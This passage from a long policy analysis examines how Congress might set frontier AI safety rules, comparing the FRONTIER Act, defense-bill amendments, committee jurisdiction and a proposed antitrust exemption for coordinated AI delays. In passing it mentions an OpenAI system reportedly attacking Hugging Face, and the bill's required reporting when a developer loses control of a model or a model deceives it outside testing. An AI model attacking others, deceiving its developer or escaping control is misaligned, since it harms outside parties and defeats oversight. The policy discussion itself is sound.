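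The defense secretary would pass the first report to the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, Cyber Command, the official in charge of the contract and several other offices. The secretary would also have to notify the House and Senate armed services committees within seven days of receiving it, so Congress should know by the Thursday of the following week. The public might never find out, because the bill requires the Pentagon to protect trade secrets and sensitive security information and doesn't require anyone to publish the report. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would receive a copy only if the defense secretary chose to send one.

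The June bill sets no fine for a company that refuses to report, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its usual remedies, such as ending the agreement. The bill tells the secretary to add the clause to existing contracts within 90 days, but under the standard terms for commercial purchases, both sides must agree to a change in writing. A developer that already had a contract could therefore refuse the clause, and the Pentagon would then have to decide whether to keep buying from it.

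The October bill's certifications could make hiding the theft riskier. If the company hid it and then certified that its earlier information was still accurate and complete, it would have made a false statement to the government, which can be a crime. If it also kept sending invoices, it could face a False Claims Act suit.

That case would be hard to win if the Pentagon had learned of the theft and kept paying, as it might well do if it relied on the model every day. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a false claim must be material to the government's decision to pay. It added that continued payment by officials who know about a violation is strong evidence that the violation was not material.

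## The case for leaving frontier AI rules to the commerce committees

Contract conditions can't bind a developer that doesn't sell to the Pentagon. To cover every frontier developer, Congress would have to pass a general law. Such laws are usually written by the committees that oversee commercial technology, which are Energy and Commerce in the House and Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate.

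The best argument for using the commerce committees is that safety rules need detailed drafting. One sentence can require AI companies to report dangerous incidents, but it takes many pages to settle which companies the rule covers, who checks the reports, how a company can appeal and what happens to state laws. Negotiators who try to settle all of that in private talks in December will probably get some of it wrong. Supporters of the commerce committees can also point to the 74-page FRONTIER Act, which tries to answer those questions.

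### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4, 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire outside auditors. It would also have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, $300 million over three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors had added text from several other bipartisan bills, on subjects ranging from whistleblowers to data center energy use.

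Labor groups, civil society groups and Democrats in Congress immediately attacked the draft's preemption of state AI laws, while Republicans said regulation could hold back innovation.

On July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that comments from researchers and civil society had improved the proposal since June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce and to the Science Committee, which had already advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

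### What developers would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
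| Large frontier developer | Those that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; send it regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Hire a federally licensed organization to keep reviewing whether the company's safeguards are good enough |

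A developer would have to publish the model report by the day it releases the model. The report would give the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-run cyberattack. A developer that released a model confidentially for national security reasons could delay publishing the report but would still have to send a copy to the Commerce Department.

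In the earlier example of a stolen model, the FRONTIER Act would give the developer 72 hours to report the theft to the Commerce Department, even if the developer had never dealt with the Pentagon. The developer could owe up to $1 million for each day the report was late. The same 72-hour limit would apply if the developer lost control of a model, or if a model deceived the developer outside a test in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

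The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A licensed reviewer, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, has to judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It's hard to see how a reviewer would calculate that for a model that might both speed up drug research and help someone make a pathogen.

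Reviewers would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems. *Policy Gradients*, a think-tank publication, favors this design because it uses the industry's own specialists and leaves the Commerce Department to license them (Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). Fathom, a group that promotes a market of independent AI verifiers, also praised the bill. But the company would choose its own reviewer, and a careless reviewer could lose its license but could be sued only for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

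The largest developers would also have a long time to prepare. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire a reviewer. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the first reviews might not start until the middle of 2028.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a company learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The essay also points out that the bill creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules, license the reviewers and receive the incident reports, but authorizes no budget for the job. The bill's only fees would cover the cost of registering companies.

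### Emergency orders and state laws

The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to 10 years.

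Under this section of the FRONTIER Act, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A defense bill could give the Pentagon that power only by expressly referring to the section. The ban also covers "conditioning" a model's release, so a developer might cite it against a Pentagon contract term. The developer would have to show that fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial reason for the term.

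In exchange for these federal powers, states could no longer impose new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules.

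The sponsors evidently intend to preempt state laws already in force, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A state might still argue that a ban on "new" obligations spares those laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no time limit on preemption, whereas the June draft would have limited it to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

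In exchange, companies would face larger fines. The June draft contained duties similar to those in the three state laws, but it allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day instead of capping a company's total liability, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explained. The FRONTIER Act keeps the daily fine.

The state rules could also end before the federal ones begin. The bill doesn't delay preemption, so it would apparently take effect when the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. For up to six months, a company that lost control of a model might not have to report it to a state or to the Commerce Department.

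### Who wants AI rules kept out of the defense bill

The people who might prefer the commerce committees have different reasons, and few have commented publicly on frontier safety rules in a defense bill.

Committee chairs have the most obvious interest in which committees write the rules. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce says it has the "broadest jurisdiction of any congressional authorizing committee". A defense bill that regulated AI developers could give part of that jurisdiction to the armed services committees. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the secretary of commerce would have to send each emergency order to the commerce and judiciary committees within three days, but wouldn't have to tell the armed services or intelligence committees.

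A commerce committee chair can defend keeping frontier AI rules on grounds of oversight, which are better than grounds of territory. The committee that writes a law usually oversees the agency that enforces it, and the commerce committees already oversee much of the Commerce Department's technology work. On September 16, ten House members urged their leaders to advance AI bills through the "committees of jurisdiction", according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). But one of the ten, Valerie Foushee, had offered an AI amendment to the defense bill that summer, so the members weren't rejecting that bill.

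The leaders of the armed services committees worry that a dispute from outside their jurisdiction will sink their bill. Mike Rogers accepts outside measures only if the leaders of the relevant committees agree to them, which allows unrelated text but excludes measures those leaders dispute. The House passed this year's bill by only four votes, so it would have failed on a tie if two supporters had switched sides over an AI rule.

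Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, goes further than Rogers. In a Townhall column in November, he called for a "clean" defense bill, meaning one without unrelated additions. His concern in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) was export controls and the harm they might do to the AI chip industry, but his argument would also exclude a safety rule for AI developers if Congress applied it consistently.

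Business groups don't apply this argument consistently. On October 6 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent the four leaders of the armed services committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). None of the provisions the Chamber singles out for support would set safety rules for AI developers. The closest is a pilot program for data centers in orbit. The Chamber also backs an extension of the Export-Import Bank and a bill against organized shoplifting, so it clearly doesn't want a bill limited to defense. It objects to measures that would cost its members money or control, such as limits on stock buybacks by Pentagon contractors.

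The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, took a similar approach in August. It supported provisions to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI and opposed a 72-hour deadline for contractors to report Chinese-linked equipment on their networks. The Senate's reporting rule for large AI contractors was not among the four provisions it wanted to change or remove.

The alliance has also supported the same measure in both kinds of bill. In June it praised the Great American AI Act draft for renewing a law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. In August it asked Congress to renew that law through the defense bill.

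Trade groups have argued on principle for a narrower defense bill at least once. Some years ago a coalition that included the Chamber opposed new programs for government and industry to hunt for cyber threats together. The coalition wanted any new powers in the defense act to be "narrowly focused on securing government systems and information", PubKGroup reported. That limit would rule out both a direct duty on AI developers and much of what the Chamber now wants from the bill.

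OpenAI supports key parts of the FRONTIER Act, and AI companies could find one set of federal rules easier to follow than different rules in three states. But the industry isn't united. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints about the audits and data-sharing duties in the June draft.

One reason to oppose secret drafting, which doesn't depend on anyone's profits, is that it gives the public less time to object. When the sponsors published their June draft, civil society groups could read all 269 pages and criticize the preemption clause long before any vote. If leaders had inserted the clause during closed talks over the defense bill, the public might have seen it only days before the House voted. The groups were objecting to the clause, not to defense bills, but the episode is good evidence for drafting in public. It also shows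 that openness doesn't guarantee influence, because the sponsors heard the objections and then removed the three-year limit.

### Have the commerce committees done any better?

An obvious objection is that the commerce committees, which have the clearest claim to the subject, haven't passed a frontier AI law either. As of September 9, Congress had taken no action on the FRONTIER Act since its introduction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One of its sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee vote that month, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after an OpenAI system attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

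Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, wouldn't set a date for the vote. On September 16 he said that "a bill of that magnitude needs work" and that the vote might not come until 2027, according to a Politico report reposted in *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026). The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. So even a committee vote might not have been enough to get the bill to the floor, since the majority's leaders decide which bills the House takes up.

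The record up to December 2026 supports the reply, but it doesn't show that the defense bill is a better choice. By early December, less than five months had passed since the FRONTIER Act's introduction, and an election took up part of that time. No defense act has imposed a general safety duty on AI developers either.

The commerce committees' longer record on technology is mixed. In 2022 Energy and Commerce approved a national privacy bill 53 to 2, but the House never voted on it. Both committees later backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress imposed this direct duty on private companies without using a defense bill, though hardly any members opposed it.

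Like the defense bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by January 3. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry coalition unrelated to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, is already asking the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The coalition also hopes for more attention to consumer protection, which fits the commerce committees much better than the armed services committees.

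The sponsors could also use both routes. In March 2024 Energy and Commerce voted 50 to 0 for a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The House passed the bill within a week, but the Senate didn't take it up. House leaders then put a revised version into a foreign aid package, which became law in April. The commerce committee had written the rule in public, and a security package got it through the Senate. If the committee approved the FRONTIER Act by a wide margin, the act could perhaps pass as part of a defense bill, but Guthrie would have to hold the committee vote first.

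## Whether committee jurisdiction and germaneness rules keep commercial AI provisions out

Guthrie can refuse to hold a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, but he can't stop House leaders from putting the same text in a defense bill. The House and Senate often set aside their rules on which committee handles a subject and which amendments belong in a bill. The rules matter mainly because setting them aside is much easier when the affected committees cooperate. The chair of an affected committee can object, or ask for something in return for not objecting.

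### What the rules cover

House Rule X lists each committee's subjects. Armed Services has "common defense generally" and the Defense Department, while Energy and Commerce has "interstate and foreign commerce generally" and consumer protection. The Science Committee has the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Senate Rule XXV is similar, except that the Senate Commerce Committee covers both interstate commerce and technology standards. Neither list mentions AI, so the choice of committee depends on what a bill would do and who would have to carry it out.

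The Speaker sends a new House bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and usually names one as the lead. The Senate normally sends a bill only to the committee responsible for its main subject. A Senate sponsor can therefore gain more than a House sponsor from emphasizing defense, because a few lines about commercial AI may not bring in a second committee if most of the bill concerns the military.

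These lists determine where a bill starts, but they don't limit what either chamber can pass. If the House Armed Services Committee wrote a section on commercial AI into the defense bill, Guthrie could ask the Speaker to send the bill to Energy and Commerce as well, which could delay it. Committee chairs usually avoid this by exchanging letters. One chair lets the bill go ahead, and the other acknowledges that the first chair's committee hasn't given up its claim to the subject. Before agreeing, the first chair can ask for the section to be changed or removed.

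Amendments also have to be germane. House Rule XVI bars any "on a subject different from that under consideration". If a member raises a point of order, the presiding officer compares the amendment's subject and purpose with the bill's, and considers which committee would normally handle the amendment's subject. Because a defense bill covers so many subjects, an amendment is more likely to relate to something in it. But a narrow provision in the bill doesn't make a general amendment germane. For example, if the bill required the Pentagon's AI contractors to report stolen models, an amendment extending that duty to every frontier developer would probably fail on a point of order.

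For most bills, the Senate requires amendments to be germane only after 60 senators vote to end debate under Rule XXII. Before that vote, a senator could offer the whole FRONTIER Act as an amendment to the defense bill. After it, the Senate applies a stricter germaneness test than the House does. If the bill contained a reporting rule for companies with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million, a senator could still propose changing the figure or deleting the rule. An amendment extending the rule to developers with no Pentagon deals would almost certainly fail the test because it would introduce a new subject.

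### How Congress sets them aside

The House usually avoids these disputes by waiving points of order in advance, in the Rules Committee's "rule" for the bill. The committee's report on the rule for the FY2026 defense bill, *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 3838)* (2025), lists three House requirements that it was waiving. One protects the Budget Committee's jurisdiction by stopping the House from considering legislation on that committee's subjects unless the committee has received or approved it.

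The Rules Committee waived all points of order against the amendments it allowed, so nobody had to decide whether each one was germane. The committee wasn't aware of any points of order and called the waiver "prophylactic".

The House Rules Committee put the same waivers in both of its rules for the FY2027 defense bill. The July rule itself added the SAVE America Act to the bill, so members couldn't use the germaneness requirement to keep the act out, even though elections are under the House Administration Committee's jurisdiction.

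The Senate can consider an amendment that isn't germane if no senator objects. Alternatively, the bill's managers can put unrelated text into a substitute, which replaces the whole bill, and have the Senate vote first on ending debate on the substitute. Other senators' amendments must then be germane to a text that already contains the unrelated provisions. An AI provision is therefore much safer in the managers' text than in an amendment a senator hopes to offer later.

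Managers are more likely to include a provision if the leaders of the committees that normally handle its subject have agreed to it, as Rogers requires. Seeking that agreement is a political practice, not a chamber rule.

Two amendments to this year's House bill show how easily the House can add another committee's subject when that committee's chair wants it included. French Hill, who chairs the Financial Services Committee, sponsored a renewal of the Defense Production Act. Sam Graves, who chairs Transportation and Infrastructure, sponsored an update to Coast Guard law. Each chair's committee has jurisdiction over the subject of his amendment. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's floor guide, the House adopted both by voice vote as part of a larger bloc. Hill's amendment has some bearing on AI because it would renew the law Biden used for his 2023 reporting order.

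A committee chair's support doesn't always get an amendment a vote, though. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, filed an amendment to require licenses for exports of certain computer chips. His committee handles export controls. An early copy of the House Rules Committee's amendment list shows 36 cosponsors, including Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee. A copy from June 23, posted by Rules Committee Democrats, lists only Mast. The Rules Committee didn't allow a vote on the amendment and hasn't explained why.

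Chip controls did better in the Senate, where the Banking Committee handles them. Elizabeth Warren, that committee's senior Democrat, joined Senator Jim Banks in pushing for three chip bills, and the managers reportedly put all three in their amendment. The news item reposted by Banks's office called this a sign of broad support among senior senators. House and Senate leaders thus appear to have treated much the same subject differently that summer, although it fell outside the armed services committees' usual jurisdiction in both chambers.

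### One testing rule, four drafts

The wording of a provision determines which committee chairs a sponsor has to persuade. Suppose a sponsor wants the government to test whether frontier AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The sponsor could place the requirement on any of three departments or on the developers.

| Who must act | Invented text | House committees | Senate committee |
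|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | *The Secretary of Defense shall test a frontier AI model for nuclear-weapons risks before the Department uses it.* | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Secretary of Energy | *The Secretary of Energy shall have the nuclear weapons laboratories test any frontier AI model that its developer submits.* | Armed Services; possibly Energy and Commerce, and Science | Armed Services, or Energy and Natural Resources if the work is mainly civilian |
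| Secretary of Commerce | *The Secretary of Commerce, acting through CAISI, shall test any frontier AI model that its developer submits.* | Science; possibly Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| The developer | *A frontier AI developer shall not release a model until CAISI has tested it for nuclear-weapons risks.* | Energy and Commerce, and Science | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |

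These are predictions, since the parliamentarians would advise on the actual referrals, but bills introduced in 2026 support several of them. The Senate sent Gillibrand's June bill, which gives orders to the defense secretary, to the Armed Services Committee. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve Obernolte's CAISI bill, H.R. 9363, which gives orders to the secretary of commerce (House Science Committee, 2026).

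Bills that would impose duties on companies go to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A bill that would require certain AI developers to report to the secretary of commerce went only to that committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 9477 (119th)* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Its prison terms might also have given the Judiciary Committee a claim, but the referral doesn't include that committee.

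The Energy Department draft is the most useful of the four for testing commercial models through a defense bill. The armed services committees already oversee the nuclear weapons laboratories, which could test models sold only to the public. The draft's one large gap is that developers could decline to submit their models.

If the sponsor closed that gap by requiring every developer to submit its models, the provision would regulate commercial companies, and Energy and Commerce would have a strong claim to jurisdiction. Replacing "CAISI" with "the Secretary of Defense" in the last draft would give Armed Services a claim as well, but Energy and Commerce would keep its own because the provision would still stop a private company from selling its product without a test. The change might help more in the Senate, where only one committee normally gets the bill.

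A bill that covers many subjects can also bring in extra committees. The American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, starts with CAISI but covers many other subjects. According to Bill Sponsor's *American Leadership in AI Act*, the House referred it to committees including Judiciary, Education and Workforce, and Ways and Means. If the sponsors tried to attach the whole bill to a defense act, each of those committees would have a reason to ask for changes. A two-page testing requirement might need agreement from only one or two committees.

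So the draft that fits most easily into a defense bill requires the least of private developers. A sponsor could start with the Defense or Energy version and try to strengthen it later, but adding a duty on companies would involve the commerce committees again.

### AI amendments to the FY2027 House bill

The amendments that House members filed to this year's defense bill provide some evidence of how this works in practice. Members filed at least 1,342 amendments to Rules Committee Print 119-33, the House's starting text for H.R. 8800, judging by the numbers in the House Rules Committee's July list. The committee allowed votes on 320, so more than three-quarters of all the amendments, on any subject, never reached the floor.

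At least 19 of the filed amendments mentioned AI in their summary or text. The Rules Committee allowed votes on 11 of them, and the House adopted all 11.

| Whom the amendment addressed | Identified | Allowed a vote | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Another department | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Private companies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No one in particular | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 11 |

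The table's record of refused amendments is incomplete. The 11 successful amendments come from the summaries in the House Republican Cloakroom's floor guide, which covers the amendments allowed a vote. The other eight come from individual texts that the Rules Committee posted and from the first 86 entries in its June 23 list. Members probably filed more AI amendments that got no vote, so the table can't be used to calculate a success rate. The table also leaves out Mast's chip amendment because its summary doesn't mention AI.

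The successful amendments asked for modest things:

- **Reports, assessments and plans:** AI-powered attacks and scams against the military, AI-assisted cyberattacks on research centers, spying on AI data centers, software for small drones, and AI in hypersonics manufacturing.
- **Using or studying AI:** a strategy for adopting AI across the Pentagon and the defense industry, partnerships with universities, more attention to China's AI capabilities, and AI for the Pentagon's financial audit.
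- **Oversight and security:** public summaries of reports on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and Ronny Jackson's voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors.

Jackson's amendment added the voluntary alternative to the Senate committee's reporting rule to the House bill. Of the 11 amendments, his comes closest to a safety rule for private companies, but it requires only the Pentagon to act.

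The eight that got no vote were more varied. Valerie Foushee's review of AI risks concerned the Pentagon, as did an attempt by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to remove a section on military technology cooperation with Israel. Three amendments would have given work to other departments. James Moylan of Guam wanted the secretary of commerce to report on China's AI industry, Michael Baumgartner of Washington wanted the secretary of state to assess foreign adversaries' use of generative AI, and Randy Fine of Florida proposed a program to promote AI exports. The other three were Bob Latta's antitrust exemption and Brad Sherman's two amendments.

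### What the count can and can't show

Some of the refused amendments resemble ones that the House adopted. Baumgartner's would have had the State Department study how foreign adversaries use AI against the United States, including for surveillance. The House adopted an amendment from Vern Buchanan, a Florida Republican, that has the Pentagon report on AI-powered attacks and on adversaries' use of AI for surveillance and targeting. Moylan wanted the Commerce Department to study China's AI capabilities, and the House adopted an amendment from Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, that has the Pentagon's AI office prioritize tracking them.

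These outcomes may have differed because the amendments were directed to different committees and officials. Moylan's amendment would send its report to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, and Baumgartner's would send its assessments to the two committees on foreign policy. Neither named the armed services committees as recipients. But Kat Cammack, another Florida Republican, won adoption of a provision for a strategy that the defense secretary would write "in coordination with" the secretary of commerce. At least in that case, another department could take part as long as the Pentagon was in charge.

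Party doesn't explain the pattern very well. Republicans controlled the House and its Rules Committee, and nine of the 11 successful AI amendments had Republican lead sponsors. But so did the four refused amendments aimed at other departments or private companies, which were led by Latta, Moylan, Baumgartner and Fine.

There are other possible explanations. Moylan's amendment runs to more than 20 pages and would require information as detailed as the transistor counts of Chinese chips and the prices of humanoid robots. A busy department might object to that whichever committee received the report. Fine's amendment would have added a new division to the defense bill. The Rules Committee might also have thought some proposals were unnecessary or could attract opposition to the whole bill.

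The committee also allows votes on some amendments outside the armed services committees' jurisdiction. Besides the Coast Guard and Defense Production Act amendments, it allowed one to restrict foreign nationals' access to the Energy Department's laboratories, and the House adopted that amendment by voice vote. It allowed another to extend the Postal Service's authority to sell a stamp that raises money for breast cancer research. It also allowed a vote on a proposal by Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, to override some state and local laws on recycling scrap metal and military equipment. These examples show that the House's procedures can accommodate a rule for private companies in a defense bill.

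The House Rules Committee also refuses amendments that clearly concern the military, such as Foushee's. E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reported that the committee refused two proposals to speed up the Pentagon's reviews of wind projects. In 2025 the committee voted 9 to 4 against allowing an amendment to withhold money for the Golden Dome missile defense system until the Pentagon passed an audit and auditors checked for corrupt contracting.

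During the same meeting in 2025, three Republicans joined the committee's four Democrats to allow a vote on repealing the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq, a subject the House assigns to the Foreign Affairs Committee. The motion passed 7 to 4 over the chairwoman's opposition. The members were evidently deciding which votes they wanted the House to hold, and jurisdiction was at most one consideration.

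The adoption of all 11 AI amendments is also weaker evidence of support than it looks. Rogers offered them in blocs, which the House adopted by voice vote, so members didn't have to record a position on any individual amendment. Most of the selection happened earlier, when the Rules Committee chose which amendments to allow and Rogers chose which to put in the blocs.

None of the 19 amendments, including Latta's, would have imposed a safety duty on a private AI developer, so they don't show whether the House would accept such a duty in a defense bill if the commerce committees' leaders agreed to it.

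## What happens to AI provisions in closed negotiations

Latta's antitrust exemption never got a vote in the House, and a similar one never got a vote in the Senate. Latta's exemption could still become law, because the leaders who negotiate the final defense bill in private can add text that neither chamber has passed and drop text that both have passed. This can help measures that have wide support but no floor time, but it can also let one or two powerful people block measures they dislike.

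### Who takes part, and what they leave on record

The armed services leaders running the 2026 talks are Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House. Their staff settle most of the text. The four consult party leaders and other committee chairs, and the White House tells them what it wants in or out. Smith helps negotiate the final bill even though the Iran war led him to argue against the House version on the day it passed, as Lee reported.

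In October 2025 Wicker warned about a very small group writing the bill. The full Senate passed its own version that month, so the negotiators started from text that every senator had been able to vote on. In 2026, only the 27 members of the Senate Armed Services Committee have voted on S. 4784. In an October 6 letter to the four leaders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce described the two chambers as already reconciling their versions. The Chamber also backed wording on organized shoplifting from the Senate manager's amendment, so it evidently thought the final bill could still include that text, although the Senate had never voted on it.

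A formal conference committee normally has to hold at least one public meeting and can't freely add new subjects, but private talks have no such rules. Outsiders can read the starting texts. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), for example, compares the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's. After the talks, outsiders can read the final text and an explanatory statement, which usually covers each rejected provision in a few lines and notes that the agreement omits it. The statement seldom explains who objected or why, and it may not mention an amendment that a senator filed but never brought to a vote.

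Negotiators write a new text, so a provision can be dropped without anyone proposing or voting to delete it. Members then vote on the whole bill. In December 2025 the House Armed Services Committee released a text of more than 3,000 pages on a Sunday night, according to MeriTalk, and the House passed it that Wednesday. A member who noticed a missing AI provision could have voted against the omission only by voting against the whole bill.

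Some provisions disappear because of a dispute about something else. CU Times (2025) reported that negotiators in the same talks removed measures to support credit unions and community lenders that had passed the Senate with overwhelming bipartisan support. America's Credit Unions, the industry's trade group, explained in *Final NDAA text contains no credit union sought provisions* that the House and Senate had disagreed over policy and dropped the bill's whole financial services title, which also covered housing and digital currency. An AI rule placed in a title with more controversial provisions could fail the same way, even if nobody objected to it.

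The four armed services leaders can also protect text that others oppose. In 2025 they kept a measure on safety technology for military aircraft near Washington, where an Army helicopter and a passenger jet had collided that January, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board and some members of Congress thought the measure's exemptions were dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Spar Over Air Crash Safety Tech in Defense Bill* (2025). But the measure concerned military flights, so the leaders needed less outside help to keep it in the bill. They would be in a weaker position to defend a rule for commercial AI.

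### What the antitrust exemption would allow

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two AI developers agreed to hold back their next models for three months, a customer could sue them for triple damages, alleging a conspiracy to limit supply. The Justice Department could also take them to court. These legal risks give developers a reason to hesitate before agreeing to slow down for safety.

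Latta's amendment, which the House Rules Committee posted in June 2026, would remove some of that risk. Companies could share information about an AI security risk, a term that covers dangers from weapons development to loss of control over a model. They could also lend each other software, hardware, data or staff to deal with such a risk. The exemption would apply to any private company, including cloud providers and chipmakers.

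Companies could also coordinate to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI. They would first have to send the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the proposed restriction. The amendment sets no waiting period and doesn't require either agency's approval, so companies could apparently start the delay the day after sending the notice. The agencies would have to keep the notice confidential, so the public might never learn of the arrangement.

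The exemption would protect only companies that acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, though the amendment would allow an "insubstantial" amount of use for other purposes. A company that received information would also need reasonable internal controls, which might mean keeping a rival's test results from its sales staff.

In an antitrust case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant broke the law. Latta's exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company claiming it would then have to prove that it met the test by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.

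Suppose two developers each discover that an unreleased model can help a beginner make a pathogen. They could exchange test results right away, but they would have to notify the two agencies before agreeing on a 60-day delay. If a customer later sued and found one email from a sales manager who was pleased about the delay, the defense might survive. It would fail if the companies had chosen 60 days largely to sell more subscriptions to their older models, even though the danger was real.

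The amendment would not require either company to act or to report dangerous models. Notice is only a condition of legal protection. A developer could find the same problem, tell nobody and release the model the next day. If a third developer refused to join the delay, the other two would have to either wait and lose customers to it or go ahead themselves.

### Three versions of the exemption

The Schiff–Banks amendment, number 6561, and the senators' later bill use the same good-faith test and burden of proof as Latta's draft, but the three differ on what companies could do and which officials would hear about it.

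| Version | What it protects when companies plan a delay | Who must receive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Latta amendment, June | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate the delay | The Attorney General and the FTC |
| Senate amendment 6561, July 13 | The same | The Attorney General |
| Schiff–Banks bill, July 23 | Coordinating the delay or entering into an agreement | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |

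Under either amendment, a plaintiff could argue that Congress had protected the conversations leading up to a delay but not the agreement to delay. That reading would defeat much of the amendment's purpose, but a cautious company lawyer would still worry about it. Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* removed the doubt by mentioning agreements expressly.

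The Schiff–Banks bill also changes when the government could stop a delay. Under Latta's amendment, the companies would lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they weren't acting in good faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", so an agency could apparently withdraw the protection through its own finding. The Schiff–Banks bill gives the FTC no role. It would let the Attorney General seek a court order if the companies couldn't prove their defense, or if the government showed that the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a pause by American developers would let a Chinese company release a more dangerous model first.

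All three versions state that the information-sharing clause doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but none applies that limit to the clause on delays. The drafters may have left it out there because an agreed delay itself limits supply, and a court could confuse it with the forbidden conduct. But the clause on delays isn't restricted to the companies' own models. Read literally, it might let several developers and a cloud company agree to limit a competitor's access to computing power if they considered its model dangerous. They would still have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely for security, but a small competitor could reasonably want clearer protection.

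### How senators secured the exemption, and who objected

The Congressional Record lists amendment 6561 as the first of 108 amendments that senators submitted to the defense bill on July 13. It describes each as "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate, this means that a senator could call up the amendment later, not that anyone had rejected it.

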